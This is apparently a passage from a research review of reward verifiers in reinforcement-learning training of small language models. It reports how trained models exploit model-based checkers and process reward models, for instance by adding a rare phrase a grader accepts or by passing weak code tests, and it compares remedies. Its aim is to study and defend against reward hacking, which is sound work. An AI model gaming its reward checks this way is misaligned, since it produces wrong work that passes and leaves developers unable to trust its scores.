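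Answers written to deceive the original 1.5B checker often succeeded too, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training wasn't strong enough to find them. General-verifier, which recovered the most correct answers in their earlier comparison, accepted up to 28.5% of the deceptive answers in the categories they highlight, while xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1%. xVerify may be harder to deceive because it outputs only a verdict, whereas the others write out reasoning that a response can influence. In a training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades, though this was one checker on one dataset.

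Gupta and Joshi describe several other model-based checkers that models learned to exploit during training.

Grading the steps of a solution doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning unsound reasoning that scores well. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step, as the only source of reward. The trained model scored 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% when the reward came from Math-Verify's grading of final answers. In one comparison, fewer than 2% of the final answers from the model trained on step scores were correct, yet the process reward model gave its solutions an average score of 0.51. A second process reward model, not used in training, gave them an average of 0.03.

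The 7B version lost almost nothing on GSM8K, so the damage depends on the model. Using the step scores only when Math-Verify rejected every response in a group brought the smaller model back to 71.0%.

### When tests accept wrong programs without much harm

The best counter-evidence comes from Zhang, who specified the main comparison and its success criteria before collecting the results. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with the original MBPP tests and separately with the extra tests from MBPP+, using five runs of 400 steps for each.

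The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the two versions finished 0.20 points apart on 292 new problems graded with extra tests. The 90% interval was from a 0.42-point advantage for the original tests to a 0.74-point advantage for the extra ones. The model also hadn't learned to exploit the weak tests more often. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

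Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps to test for a later rise in exploitation, and did not detect any. The result is convincing for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B but weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, because the test had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise over the full run.

The untrained models already made the mistakes that the weak tests rewarded. On the problem that produced the largest lasting group of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. This makes sense if the grading errors are specific to particular problems. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass one problem's tests, but the same bug won't earn a reward on other problems. A list of train names, by contrast, passes on every puzzle. The original tests also required a program to get much of the task right, and only about half of the suspect programs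 were wrong.

An average could still hide some harm. On new problems where the original tests were weak, the Qwen model trained with the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained with the extra tests. For DeepSeek-Coder, the difference was 1.4 points in the opposite direction, so there is no consistent effect. All three models were small and the programs were short. Larger models might find tricks that work across many problems, such as listing the expected outputs.

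### Replacing a rule with a model

Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model usually reduces false negatives and adds false positives. Error rates measured before training aren't enough to determine whether the change is worthwhile. In the invented example below, the rule-based checker rejects correct answers written in one common notation, and the language model accepts any answer that contains a certain rare phrase.

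| | Rule-based checker | Language-model checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected before training | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 0% | 1% |
| J before training | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| What the model may learn | To avoid the notation | To add the phrase |
| J if it learns this completely | 1.00 | 0 |

The language model looks better before training but becomes useless if the phrase spreads. If its false positives were instead scattered across unrelated problems, its J would stay near 0.97. J for the rules would stay near 0.90 if their rejections came from inconsistent reference answers that no single notation could match. If both conditions held, the language model would be the better choice.

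This helps explain why Huang and colleagues' original 1.5B checker improved training while the more accurate fine-tuned version failed. A larger checker may help. When Plesner and colleagues graded programs with a 30B language model instead of the 4B one, the best true score rose from 70.4% to 87.1%. This evidence is limited because each result comes from a single run and the checkers differed in more than size.

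Training can also rely less on the checker's acceptances. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers but whose rejections are reliable. Before training, about 21% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests in CodeContests were wrong, as were 65% of those that passed in another collection, TACO. The paper's method makes rejected responses less likely but never directly rewards accepted ones. It makes larger changes when the checker accepts more of the responses to a problem, and no changes when the checker rejects them all.

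Before training, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 46.9% of problems across five benchmarks at least once in 16 attempts. This rose to 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% with the new method. GRPO therefore helped despite many false positives. Some of the new method's advantage may come from preserving a wider variety of responses, which helps when only one of 16 has to be right. The method suits program tests better than rule-based mathematics checkers, which rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones.

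For mathematics, the evidence favours keeping the rule-based grader and rechecking the answers it rejects with a model that outputs only a verdict. Developers should also have a separate grader check a sample of responses throughout training, as Huang and colleagues did.
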